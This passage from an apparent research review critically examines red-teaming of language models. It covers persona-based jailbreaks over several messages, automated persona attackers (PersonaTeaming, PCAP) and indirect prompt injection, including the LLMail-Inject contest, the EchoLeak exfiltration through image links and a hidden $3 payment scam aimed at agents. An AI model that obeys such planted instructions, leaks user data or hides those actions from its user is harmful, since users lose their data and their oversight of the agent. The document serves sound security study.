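Here $h$ is the activity at one layer of the model, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the activity's position along the axis, and $\tau$ is the floor. If the position is 3 and the floor is 5, the minimum is −2 and the formula raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and the activity stays the same.

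Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to persona attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This reduction is relative, so an initial attack success rate between 65.3% and 88.5% would fall to roughly 26% to 35%. The team used these same attacks to choose the best setting, so capping may work less well on new attacks.

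The floor doesn't carry over well between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Similarity to the English axis, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In every language except English, the model's default state lay below the English floor, so capping would alter even ordinary answers.

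Steering was less sensitive to language. Yoo and colleagues combined a well-known persona jailbreak with harmful requests in nine languages. Strong steering toward the assistant lowered the rate of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%, while steering away from it raised the rate to 57.7%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one changed the results by only about two percentage points.

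The assistant axis can't fully explain refusal. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that removing a separate refusal direction made models answer attacks they would otherwise have refused, without any change of character.

### A role built up over several messages

*Persona Attack* (Park, Ju and colleagues, 2026) assigns the role over several messages. In three preparatory messages, the attacker asks the model to imitate another language model, sets a format for its later answers, and discourages it from masking details. The attacker then asks the harmful question in a further message that uses the format.

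"Memory" in this study means the history of the current conversation. With manual memory, the testers pasted all earlier messages and replies in front of each new one. With state-based memory, OpenAI's Responses API kept the history for GPT-4o, and the LangChain library kept it for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta.

They asked 60 harmful questions and measured two rates, both as shares of the 60. ASR counts every response that isn't a refusal. FAR is stricter and counts only detailed answers that follow all the earlier instructions and leave nothing masked.

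| Target model and measure | All in one message | Several messages, manual memory | Several messages, state-based memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ASR | 75.0% | 88.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o, FAR | 63.3% | 83.3% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ASR | 20.0% | 5.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, FAR | 18.3% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

On GPT-4o, sending the messages separately raised the number of successes from 45 to 57 with state-based memory. The difference between the two kinds of memory was only four questions, which could easily be chance. (The paper also gives the one-message result as 44 successes in another place.)

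The Llama results are harder to explain. Park and colleagues suspect that Meta's training against many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the context with harmful examples, also protected the model against attacks spread over several messages. But if so, the same messages shouldn't have done so much better with state-based memory. They can only suggest that something in the memory software made the difference.

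They describe the attack as a contest between following instructions and staying safe:

$$P = \alpha \cdot P_{\text{instruction}} + \beta \cdot P_{\text{safety}}$$

The attack works when the weight $\alpha$ is greater than the weight $\beta$. This restates the competing-objectives explanation in symbols. The team never measured either weight, so the experiments don't test the explanation. When the model refused an especially dangerous request, they inferred that $\beta$ had risen, and any result can be made to fit if the weights are inferred from the outcome.

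The claim that instructions have more effect as they accumulate also seems to conflict with the finding by Lu and colleagues that the latest message matters most. Both may be right, since the final message in this attack repeats the format and so helps keep the model in its role. Separate messages also leave a record of the model's own compliant replies, which the one-message version lacks.

The study also can't show whether the role or the answer format made the attacks succeed, because every combination the team lists includes both. In a larger run on GPT-4o, the team counted 440 of 520 attacks (84.6%) as successes, but it only checked the responses for refusal phrases. The team also attacked ChatGPT, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta and found Claude relatively robust. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

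### Delivery and the form of the answer

Damianakis and Psounis give a persona the same label whether it arrives directly or in retrieved content, but the attacker's task differs. An attacker who plants a persona in a web page must first get the model to treat retrieved text as an instruction. The attacker also usually can't reply to the model, so the role and the request have to arrive together, unless the application saves the text and loads it later. The experiments on persona modulation, the assistant axis and conversation memory all used system prompts or user messages, so their success rates may not hold for planted personas.

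Wherever the persona appears, the model can still refuse when it starts to answer, so attackers often dictate the form of the answer as well. This can be effective even without a persona. In tests by Bosco and Srinivasan, one such attack, known as prefix injection, succeeded in 98% of attempts on Falcon-Mamba-7B. Amplifying the refusal direction whenever a detector flagged the prompt cut this to 5%, but returning a fixed refusal to flagged prompts worked just as well.

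A fixed format doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. In some of the failures Park and colleagues recorded, GPT-4o followed the format but declined to fill in the harmful part. Su and colleagues saw a similar result in models that earlier methods had trained to comply when a trigger word appeared. The models typically opened with an agreeable phrase but gave no usable detail, so they scored 0% under a rule that required actionable content. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases would have counted those answers as successes.

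## Giving the attacker model a role

"Persona-based" red teaming can refer to persona hijacking, where the target model takes on a new role, or to a method where the attacker model takes on a role and the target keeps its usual one. For example, if a tester tells the attacker model to write as a teacher, it might write as a music teacher who needs song lyrics because she has lost her handout. If told to write as a wedding singer, it would probably invent a different excuse. The target sees only the finished message, not the persona description.

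The attacker's role is therefore part of the search method rather than a construction itself. It affects which attacks the system tries. For example, an attacker model writing as a novelist could tell the target to play a character, and both models would then have a persona.

### PersonaTeaming

People with different backgrounds think of different attacks, and an automated system may miss many of them. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, tried to add some of this variety to an existing system. *RainbowPlus* (2025) describes that system, which keeps an archive of attack prompts and rewrites them for different combinations of risk category (such as discrimination) and attack style (such as misspelling). PersonaTeaming adds a persona:

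1. The system picks a seed prompt, which is a harmful request from a public collection called HarmBench.
2. The tester supplies a persona, or a model invents one to suit the seed prompt. If a model invents it, a judge rates how well the new persona and the current one fit the prompt, and the system keeps the better one.
3. The attacker model rewrites the prompt as that person might phrase it, within the chosen risk category and attack style.
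4. The target model answers, and a judge labels the answer safe or unsafe.

The rating in step 2 is a guess made before the attack. It doesn't take into account which personas have succeeded so far.

The team wrote four personas by hand. Two were "red-teaming experts" (a political strategist and a historical revisionist), described by their skills and motives. The other two were ordinary users (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor), described by their demographics and daily habits.

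In the 2025 test, GPT-4o was the attacker, target and judge, with 2,000 prompts per condition. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six targets: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen2.5 models and two Gemini 2.5 models. Success rates are per attempt. The diversity score is 1 minus Self-BLEU, which measures how much of each prompt's wording recurs in the other prompts.

| Condition | ASR on GPT-4o | Mean ASR, six targets | Mean diversity, six targets |
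|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With political strategist | 18% | 21.0% | 0.553 |
| With historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| With stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| With yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| With generated experts | 23% | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With generated users | 15% | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas raised the success rate, while ordinary-user personas made little difference. The gains also varied by target. The historical revisionist added 17 points on GPT-4o but only three on each Gemini model, and the generated experts added nothing on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reported diversity averages for the fixed personas look too high. The strategist's average is listed as 0.553, for example, but the paper's results for each target average about 0.50.

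PersonaTeaming's baseline is surprisingly low given the average success rate of 81.1% that *RainbowPlus* reports on HarmBench across twelve models. The two studies tested mostly different models and may have counted successes differently, so PersonaTeaming's gains are meaningful only relative to its own baseline runs.

### Which parts of a persona matter

In the 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues suggest that demographic and situational details, such as age, family and daily routine, increase diversity because they give the attacker model new settings and vocabulary. Explicit motives and goals seem to increase success instead.

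They call this answer preliminary, and the evidence for it is thin. They never tested the attributes by adding or removing them one at a time. Of the two fixed users, only the yoga instructor scored above the baseline on diversity. The expert descriptions also contain more than motives. The strategist's skills include psychological manipulation and targeted misinformation, so his success may come from these tactics rather than from having a goal.

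The team then built an interface for writing personas and tried it with 11 industry practitioners. Ten wrote a persona based on themselves, usually including their hobbies and background. When they wrote about someone else, they focused on skills and were more willing to push toward harmful content. One said that writing "I" felt too close. Personas may therefore help human testers explore requests they would otherwise avoid, but the resulting prompts may be less like what a real user would write.

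Editing prompts seemed to matter more than writing personas. The number of further edits to the generated prompts correlated strongly with successful attacks ($r$ = 0.79), while the number of personas written correlated negatively ($r$ = −0.68). There were only 11 participants, and because sessions lasted about half an hour, this may only mean that those who kept writing personas had less time to edit. Everyone also used the persona tool last, after practising by hand and with RainbowPlus-style categories, so the study can't separate the tool's effect from the effect of practice.

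### Persona-conditioned adversarial prompting

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (PCAP; Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) combines personas with a different search method. It builds on Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, an attacker model writes several versions of a prompt and discards those that have drifted off topic. The target model answers the rest, a judge scores the answers, and the best prompts go into the next round.

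PCAP runs one such search for each of six invented people. A model first rewrites the harmful goal to suit each person's life. Each search also gets two randomly chosen strategy cards, which briefly describe tactics such as persuasion or historical framing and give examples. The searches run in parallel until one succeeds or all reach their limit.

The team tested five attacker models against GPT-OSS 120B, the larger version of OpenAI's open-weight model, using 50 harmful goals and three runs. Success rates here are per goal. The last two columns show the reported number of successful prompts divided by the number of queries to the target.

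| Attacker model | ASR, TAP | ASR, PCAP | Queries per goal, TAP | Queries per goal, PCAP | Successes per 100 queries, TAP | Successes per 100 queries, PCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% | 97.3% | 56 | 90 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% | 98.7% | 37 | 169 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% | 98.0% | 69 | 136 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% | 100% | 30 | 88 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
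| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% | 99.3% | 53 | 99 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

PCAP found about two to six times as many successful prompts per goal as TAP. For four of the five attackers it also found more per query, so the extra queries don't explain the whole gain. With the fifth, Granite 3.3 8B, it found less than half as many per query as TAP.

The gains in success rate are harder to attribute to personas because one TAP search is compared with six PCAP searches. If six independent TAP searches each had a 57.7% chance on every goal, at least one would succeed on 99% of goals. The real figure would be lower because some goals are harder than others, but six TAP searches would still be the fair comparison. Morasso and colleagues only projected how efficient several TAP searches would be and didn't run them.

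Their ablation, which tests the parts separately, also suggests that personas add little to the success rate. Adding only the strategy cards to TAP raised the success rate by 34.7 points with the Llama attacker, to about 92%. The personas and the five extra searches together account for the remaining gain of about five points. Personas without cards mainly increased the number of successful prompts, by 1.42 per goal with Llama and 0.42 with Granite 3.3 8B.

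Another difference is that TAP's instructions give the attacker model an agreeable opening line for the target's answer. The team removed this line from PCAP and got better results. With the line, PCAP with Granite 3.3 8B succeeded on 81.2% of goals, below TAP's 88.7%. The team reports results with and without the line only for PCAP, so if the TAP runs kept it, part of PCAP's advantage comes from removing it.

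The results are also less certain because the target, GPT-OSS 120B, judged its own answers. The team checked a subset of its verdicts against only one person's judgments (Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). PCAP also rewrites each goal to suit a persona, so a successful prompt may ask for something milder than the original goal.

### Transfer to guardrails

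The team also sent every prompt from the searches, successful or not, to two guardrails, which are separate models that screen messages for harmful content. Depending on the attacker, between 14% and 33% of prompts got past IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, and between 29% and 55% got past Meta's Llama Guard 3. The paper's summary gives "30–58%", which doesn't match these results.

Passing a guardrail helps an attacker only if the target then complies. Of the prompts that had succeeded against GPT-OSS 120B, 64% to 87% also passed Granite Guardian and 66% to 96% passed Llama Guard. A shorter paper on the same experiments, *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)* (Morasso, Halimi and colleagues, 2026), gives joint success rates of 2% to 6%. Its figures are lower because it divides the same counts by all prompts instead of the successful ones. Neither paper gives a transfer rate for TAP's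 prompts, so the personas may not have affected the result.

### Training on the attacks

The team then used 300 successful prompts to train adapters, which are small sets of added weights, to make three models refuse. It tested the models on 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 400 harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before | Harmful prompts refused, after | ASR of new PCAP attacks, before | ASR of new PCAP attacks, after |
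|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 36% | 99% | 100% | 34–76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 86% | 100% | 97–100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 26% | 99% | 49–91% | 8–31% |

The ranges cover three attacker models. Llama refused three times as many fixed test prompts as before, but PCAP still achieved nearly every attack goal against it, though it needed two to four times as many queries. A model can therefore learn to refuse a fixed set of prompts without becoming much harder to attack with a system that keeps revising its prompts.

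The improvements in Granite and Qwen may also be overstated, since the new attacks seem to have used the same 50 goals as the training data. After the longest training, Granite refused 34 of the 400 harmless prompts, up from eight.

### New wording or new attacks?

Both teams say that personas widen coverage, but most of their diversity measures compare wording or general meaning. Two prompts can use the same trick and still score as diverse if one is about parenting and the other about yoga.

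Deng and colleagues tried to get closer to the attack itself by measuring what changed between a successful prompt and a reference prompt:

$$e_i = \text{Em}(p_i) - \text{Em}(q_i) \qquad D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert$$

Here $\text{Em}$ turns a prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, $p_i$ is one of $n$ successful prompts, and its reference $q_i$ is either its seed or the most similar failed prompt. $D$ is the average distance between the changes from $q_i$ to $p_i$, so it would be zero if every successful prompt differed from its reference in the same way. Across the six targets, generated users raised $D$ by 4% with seeds as the reference and by 6% with failed prompts. These increases are small, and some of them could come from new topics.

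The words typical of successful prompts suggest that the personas often repeated an attack style RainbowPlus already had, which moves a request into the past. RainbowPlus's own successful prompts stood out for words such as "historical", "prohibition" and "era". The best persona, the historical revisionist, does much the same thing. Even for the stay-at-home mother, six of the ten most distinctive terms were historical, including "1920s" and "great depression". That persona added "homemade" and "mom discreetly", but many of its successful prompts also seem to have moved the request into the past.

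The 2025 test had 200 rounds of ten prompts each. On GPT-4o, generated experts doubled the per-attempt success rate from 11% to 23%, but the share of rounds with at least one success only rose from 44% to 47%. So most of the extra successes came in rounds that already had one. The historical revisionist had at least one success in far more rounds than the baseline (78%), while the yoga instructor did so in fewer (40%).

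PCAP's successful prompts were spread more evenly across strategies than TAP's. However, PCAP assigns strategy cards at random and tells the attacker model to use no others, which could produce the even spread without any personas. Prompts that asked the target to role-play still made up 30% to 50% of successful prompts. A filter for near-duplicates removed 35% to 44% of candidates, depending on the attacker, so unfiltered training data from such a search may contain many repeated attacks.

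A better test would give searches with and without personas the same cards and the same number of queries, and count the distinct strategies and goals each reached.

### Invented people and real users

Deng and colleagues say their method isn't designed to imitate how real people with these backgrounds would attack a model. They also found some of the personas stereotypical. PCAP's personas are even further from ordinary users, because its generator writes a benign character and a morally questionable one each time, and the system keeps only the questionable one.

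Other research suggests caution about invented people in general. In a survey for *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants could mostly tell AI-generated personas from human-written ones, and noted that the generated ones tended to follow stereotypes. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites evidence that the wording of the instructions can substantially change how a model portrays people, and that models often do worse with marginalised groups.

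Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, ran 30 tests comparing simulated users with the results of real studies. Newer and larger models weren't reliably more accurate, but some set-ups scored above 95 out of 100 on certain behaviour tests, for example with instructions to weigh privacy risks against benefits.

Variety and realism don't have to conflict, either. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes a system that optimises personas for variety. Its personas matched 1,000 real people's answers to a personality questionnaire better than personas based on demographic data did. This is encouraging, but questionnaire answers don't show how someone would talk to a chatbot or attack one.

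Personas of ordinary users may be more useful for finding harm that doesn't involve an attack. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities. The harm built up over many turns as supportive-sounding replies reinforced a user's problem, and it didn't require any single catastrophic reply. *SimAI* (2026) also used simulated vulnerable users and found flattery, harmful advice and uncritical agreement with delusions. A test that scores one prompt and one answer at a time could easily miss such failures, so a low success rate for ordinary-user personas in PersonaTeaming doesn't mean ordinary users are safe.

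## Instructions planted in retrieved content

The attackers in the persona experiments could write to the target model directly and read its answers. An outsider who plants an instruction in an email or a web page usually can't do either. The instruction reaches the model only if the email or page is retrieved as part of someone else's request, and the attacker may never learn whether that happened.

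### From planted text to action

In the forwarding example, the outsider's attempt to get the meeting notes has five stages:

1. The outsider plants the instruction by emailing it to an employee.
2. The employee asks the assistant for something, and the application retrieves the email and copies it into the context.
3. The model reads the text as an instruction instead of as material to summarise.
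4. The assistant acts on the instruction and gets the details right, including the address.
5. The reply to the employee leaves the forwarding out.

The notes are gone whatever the reply says, so an attack can succeed without the last stage. But an employee who sees nothing odd won't report the attack, and the attacker can try again.

Let $L$, $R$, $F$ and $A$ stand for passing the first four stages: the text lands, the application retrieves it, the model follows it, and the action goes through. The chance of success is

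$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(L)\cdot\Pr(R \mid L)\cdot\Pr(F \mid L,R)\cdot\Pr(A \mid L,R,F)$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is a rate among the cases that passed every earlier stage. If the attacker also needs a silent reply, the probability of getting one is a fifth factor. If a filter screens incoming text, the probability of getting past it is another factor, placed between the factors for retrieving the planted instruction and following it.

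The numbers below are invented.

| Stage | Starting point | More persuasive text | Text that matches more queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email lands in the mailbox | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Application retrieves it | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Model follows it | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Notes go to the right address | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| **Whole attack** | **2.7%** | **5.4%** | **13.5%** |

Retrieval is the weak stage here. The application retrieves the email only 9% of the time, so the attack would succeed no more often than that even if the model obeyed every planted instruction without error. If success also required that the reply not mention the planted instruction, and half of the replies met that requirement, the starting rate would fall to 1.35%.

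A test that puts the email straight into the context measures only the last two factors. In this example the result would be 30%, about eleven times the rate for the whole attack.

A low success rate can still be useful to an attacker, since many agents may read the same web page. At 2.7%, a thousand readings would produce 27 successes on average.

### Matching a query the attacker doesn't write

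In a direct jailbreak, the first two factors are both 1 because the user's message always enters the context. The attack's success therefore depends only on how the model responds.

Retrieval adds a contest with other documents, because only the $k$ passages that best match the query enter the context. If $q$ is the query and $d_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th best of the legitimate passages, the planted text $x$ gets in when

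$$\text{sim}(q, x) > \text{sim}(q, d_{(k)})$$

The attacker writes $x$ but not $q$ or the competing passages. The attacker can guess what people will ask and fill $x$ with matching words, or pick a subject so obscure that few other documents cover it.

Some applications retrieve content without searching by topic. An assistant that summarises the latest emails selects them by date, so the attacker needs to time the email well rather than match the wording of a query. A browser assistant may read whatever page the user has open.

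Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect injection in 2023. They mainly showed what could happen after retrieval, such as an attacker stealing data or controlling the calls an application made to other software.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) made retrieval part of the attack. They built each planted text from two parts, one to make the search select it for a chosen question and one to make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. With five planted texts per question in a database of millions, they reported a success rate of about 90%, assuming that somebody asks the chosen question. The texts contained false information rather than commands, so the attack is closely related to prompt injection but not strictly an example of it.

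### A contest with an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) measured the later stages together in a public contest. Contestants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a specified message to a specified address. Each of the four levels used a fixed request from the simulated user.

| Level | What the user asks for | Emails in the context | How the attacker's email gets in |
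|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the two latest emails | 2 | Always included, in second place |
| 2 | A summary of the ten latest emails | 10 | Always included, in the middle |
| 3 | Information about a named project | 10 | It must be among the ten best matches |
| 4 | Information about a quarterly budget | 10 | It must be among the ten best matches |

At Level 4, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email, which made the attack a small data theft.

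The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, an open-weight model from Microsoft, or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The organisers paired each model and level with one of five defences, for 40 combinations in all:

- Prompt Shield, a Microsoft classifier that looks for injections in the text.
- TaskTracker, which looks for a change of task in a model's internal activity after it reads the emails.
- A second language model with instructions to flag injections.
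- Spotlighting, which marks the emails as data and tells the assistant not to follow instructions inside them.
- All of these together.

Contestants knew how the defences worked but couldn't see the assistant's replies, its system prompt or the exact name of its email tool. After each submission, they learned which stages it had passed, which is more help than most real attackers would get.

The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. A second phase that spring added 90,916 submissions and 110 teams. The two phases together produced 208,095 distinct attack texts from 839 participants.

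### Where the attacks failed

The main phase gives a real version of the probability chain, starting with emails already in the mailbox. Counts are rounded.

| Stage | Submissions left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 | |
| Retrieved | 362,000 | 98% |
| Not flagged by a detector | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant called the email tool | 7,200 | 4% |
| Right address | 6,100 | 85% |
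| Right message | 3,000 | 49% |

Only 0.8% of submissions passed every stage. Damianakis and Psounis give about 2%, but they count distinct texts and include a second contest.

The 98% retrieval rate is weak evidence of how often real searches would retrieve an attacker's email. Levels 1 and 2 always included the email, so all of the roughly 9,000 misses came from Levels 3 and 4. Even in those levels, contestants knew the retrieval set-up, and some used the subject line to improve the match. A stranger trying to get an email into a company's search results would have a harder time.

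The stages also affected each other. Of the emails that detectors flagged, 19% would have triggered the email tool, compared with 4% of those that got through. The wording that makes an assistant act also seems to make an email look suspicious. But some contestants sent harmless messages just to probe the defences, which would exaggerate the difference.

This makes it risky to multiply rates from separate tests. About half of the retrieved emails avoided detection, and about 11% triggered the tool, flagged or not. Multiplying these rates gives nearly 6% for emails that did both, but the actual figure was 2%.

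### What a patient team could do

The success rate per submission depends heavily on where teams spent their effort, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted how many of the teams that tried a combination eventually solved it. The table shows this share for GPT-4o-mini at Level 4. It also shows the average number of submissions before a team's first success, across all levels, and the share of tool-triggering attacks each defence flagged in a later rerun.

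| Defence | Teams that solved Level 4 | Submissions before first success | Attacks flagged in rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not reported | does not flag |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–95% |
| Second language model | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All together | 17% | not reported | 99.8% (detectors only) |

The second language model missed only six attacks in a thousand, but almost a third of teams got past it at Level 4 by making hundreds of attempts. A defence that stops nearly every attempt can still fail against an attacker who can make many of them, as automated attackers can.

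Level 1 had the lowest team success rate against GPT-4o-mini, although its attack email was always in the context. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the model easier to attack. But the position of the email changed along with the number of emails, so the contest can't show which of the two mattered.

The texts that worked also differed between models. Phi-3 followed plain orders, while GPT-4o-mini usually followed only text that seemed to continue the user's task. Top teams often imitated the markers that separate messages in a chat, but one successful email was just a chatty reminder from a supposed colleague. Such emails are hard for classifiers to detect because ordinary work email is full of requests.

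In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all defences in place. Several things changed at once, so this result can't be attributed to any one of them, and the phase used only Levels 1 and 2, where retrieval was automatic. With the main phase's settings, the combined detectors wrongly flagged 10% of 1,000 real business emails.

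### The same attacks on later models

Abdelnabi and colleagues then tried the collected attacks on models that weren't in the contest, without adapting the texts.

| Target model | ASR per attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.0% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.8% |

Any unauthorised use of the email tool counted as a success here, so these rates aren't comparable with the 0.8% from the contest, where an attack also had to get past the defences and send the right message.

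The comparison with older benchmarks is more informative. Meta trained SecAlign specifically to resist injections, and attacks on it succeed less than 5% of the time on AgentDojo. Against GPT-5, they succeed at most 0.2% of the time on the agent benchmarks the team cites. Those benchmarks combine a few templates with many situations, whereas the contest collected thousands of different attack ideas from people. GPT-5 also received the emails as tool results, so it should have treated them as having no authority.

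The attacks also worked on other tasks. On GPT-4o, 37% worked when the assistant was changed to a data-analysis agent. After another model rewrote the attacks for new goals, 28% triggered a file upload and 45% deleted a calendar entry.

GPT-5.4 also wrote 500 new attacks from a summary of the successful strategies. Ninety (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2%) on GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the failed attacks, so these rates are closer to lower bounds on the models' vulnerability than to estimates of it.

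### When the attacker has read the conversation

The contestants in LLMail-Inject knew roughly what the user wanted. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how much it helps an attacker to have read the user's earlier conversation with the agent. The attacker can't change that conversation and can plant only one message. For example, if a transfer failed earlier, the message might present a payment to the attacker as the way to fix it.

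The system works in three steps:

1. It extracts details from the conversation, such as deadlines, preferences and unfinished tasks, and selects one.
2. It writes the planted message so that this detail seems to justify the attacker's request, for instance by making the request urgent.
3. After the attack, it records any reason the target model gave for refusing.

The team tested it on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both put the message where the agent will read it. The experiment therefore measures the later stages but not retrieval.

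| Attack | AgentDojo ASR | InjecAgent ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own attack | 20.3% | 40.8% |
| ChatInject, the strongest rival | 32.3% | 85.8% |
| ContextLure | 33.8% | 87.3% |

These AgentDojo results are for Qwen3.5-27B. The abstract gives ContextLure's rate as 67.4%, but in the results table that number is the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's own task. On the other three models in that comparison, ContextLure's rate ranged from 11.2% to 41.1%.

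ContextLure beat its strongest rival by only 1.5 points on each benchmark. Most of its improvement over a plain attack came from more persuasive writing, which doesn't require access to the conversation. In a separate test on AgentDojo without defences, the plain attack succeeded 24.6% of the time. Adding a detail from the conversation raised this to 29.5%, while rewriting the message without any such detail raised it to 38.0%. Doing both raised it to 44.6%.

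The detail raised the success rate of rewritten attacks against three of the five defences and lowered it slightly against the other two. The team gives no margins of error, so the small differences may be noise.

Selecting the detail carefully mattered for one model but not another. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the best combination of style and detail was an urgent style with a task-related event. It succeeded 84.0% of the time, against 42.4% for the same style with a randomly chosen detail. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best combination used a random detail.

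Han and colleagues also report how often the user's and the attacker's goals both succeeded. This could have shown whether attacks stay unnoticed, since a user whose own task gets done has less reason to look closer, but some of these figures can't be right. For the Slack tasks, they report that both goals succeeded in 47.4% of runs, but that the attacker's goal succeeded in only 40.8%.

The conversations were synthetic and only five messages long. A real attacker would first have to gain access to the conversation, perhaps through a malicious plugin, and may then already have the information they would use an injection to steal.

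### EchoLeak

Researchers have shown that the whole chain can work in a commercial product. In January 2025 the security group Aim Labs found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public reports:

1. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email. Its instructions appear to address the employee, which helps them get past a filter for injections.
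2. The employee later asks Copilot about something else, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software tries to load the image and so sends the information to the attacker's server.
5. The email also tells Copilot not to mention it, so the employee sees at most a broken image.

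*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot in which a planted email could make it search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the user had to click the link. The flaw was discovered in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. EchoLeak's fourth stage removed the need for a click, so a cautious user could no longer reduce the attack's chance of success by avoiding the link.

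Aim Labs reported EchoLeak privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of an injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, although the only known theft was Aim Labs' own demonstration. Reddy and Gujral's case study describes an attack route that worked but doesn't measure how often each stage succeeds.

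### What people plant on the web

Web scans have the opposite limitation, because they find text that real people planted but can't show whether any agent obeyed it.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl archive. They found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and technical headers.

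Many of the instructions weren't attacks on users at all. One instruction can have several purposes, so the categories overlap.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly with nonsense output | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
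| Stealing data | 13 |

The most common template was only a request for random numbers. Website owners had put most of the instructions on their own sites, often to annoy or stop the companies that collect web text for AI.

The team also planted instructions in web pages that 13 models had to summarise. Across 5,200 trials, compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

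Google scanned the same archive over several months and published its results in April 2026. It searched for typical phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and checked them by hand. Most of the planted instructions it found were pranks, attempts to improve search rankings, advice for AI summaries or warnings to stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they looked like experiments and seemed unlikely to work.

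Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The figure measures attempts rather than successful attacks.

Both scans started by searching for known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, so they would have missed a planted text that read like the chatty reminder in LLMail-Inject. The scans may therefore undercount attacks and make them look cruder than they are. Google's scan also left out most social media.

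The security firm Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thought templates shared across several sites suggested organised tools.

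### A payment scam and 26 models

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two cases with clearer criminal intent. In the first, an attacker set up a website posing as the documentation for a fake Python library. Keywords for common programming problems helped the site appear in search results, making agents more likely to retrieve it, and a made-up library has few competing pages. In hidden text, the attacker told agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error and explained how to pay. The attacker had also linked ten code repositories to similar sites.

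The small price may help the attack at the action stage. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that attackers may ask for $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler gives one result per model instead of a rate over repeated runs, so a model that did not pay might pay on another run.

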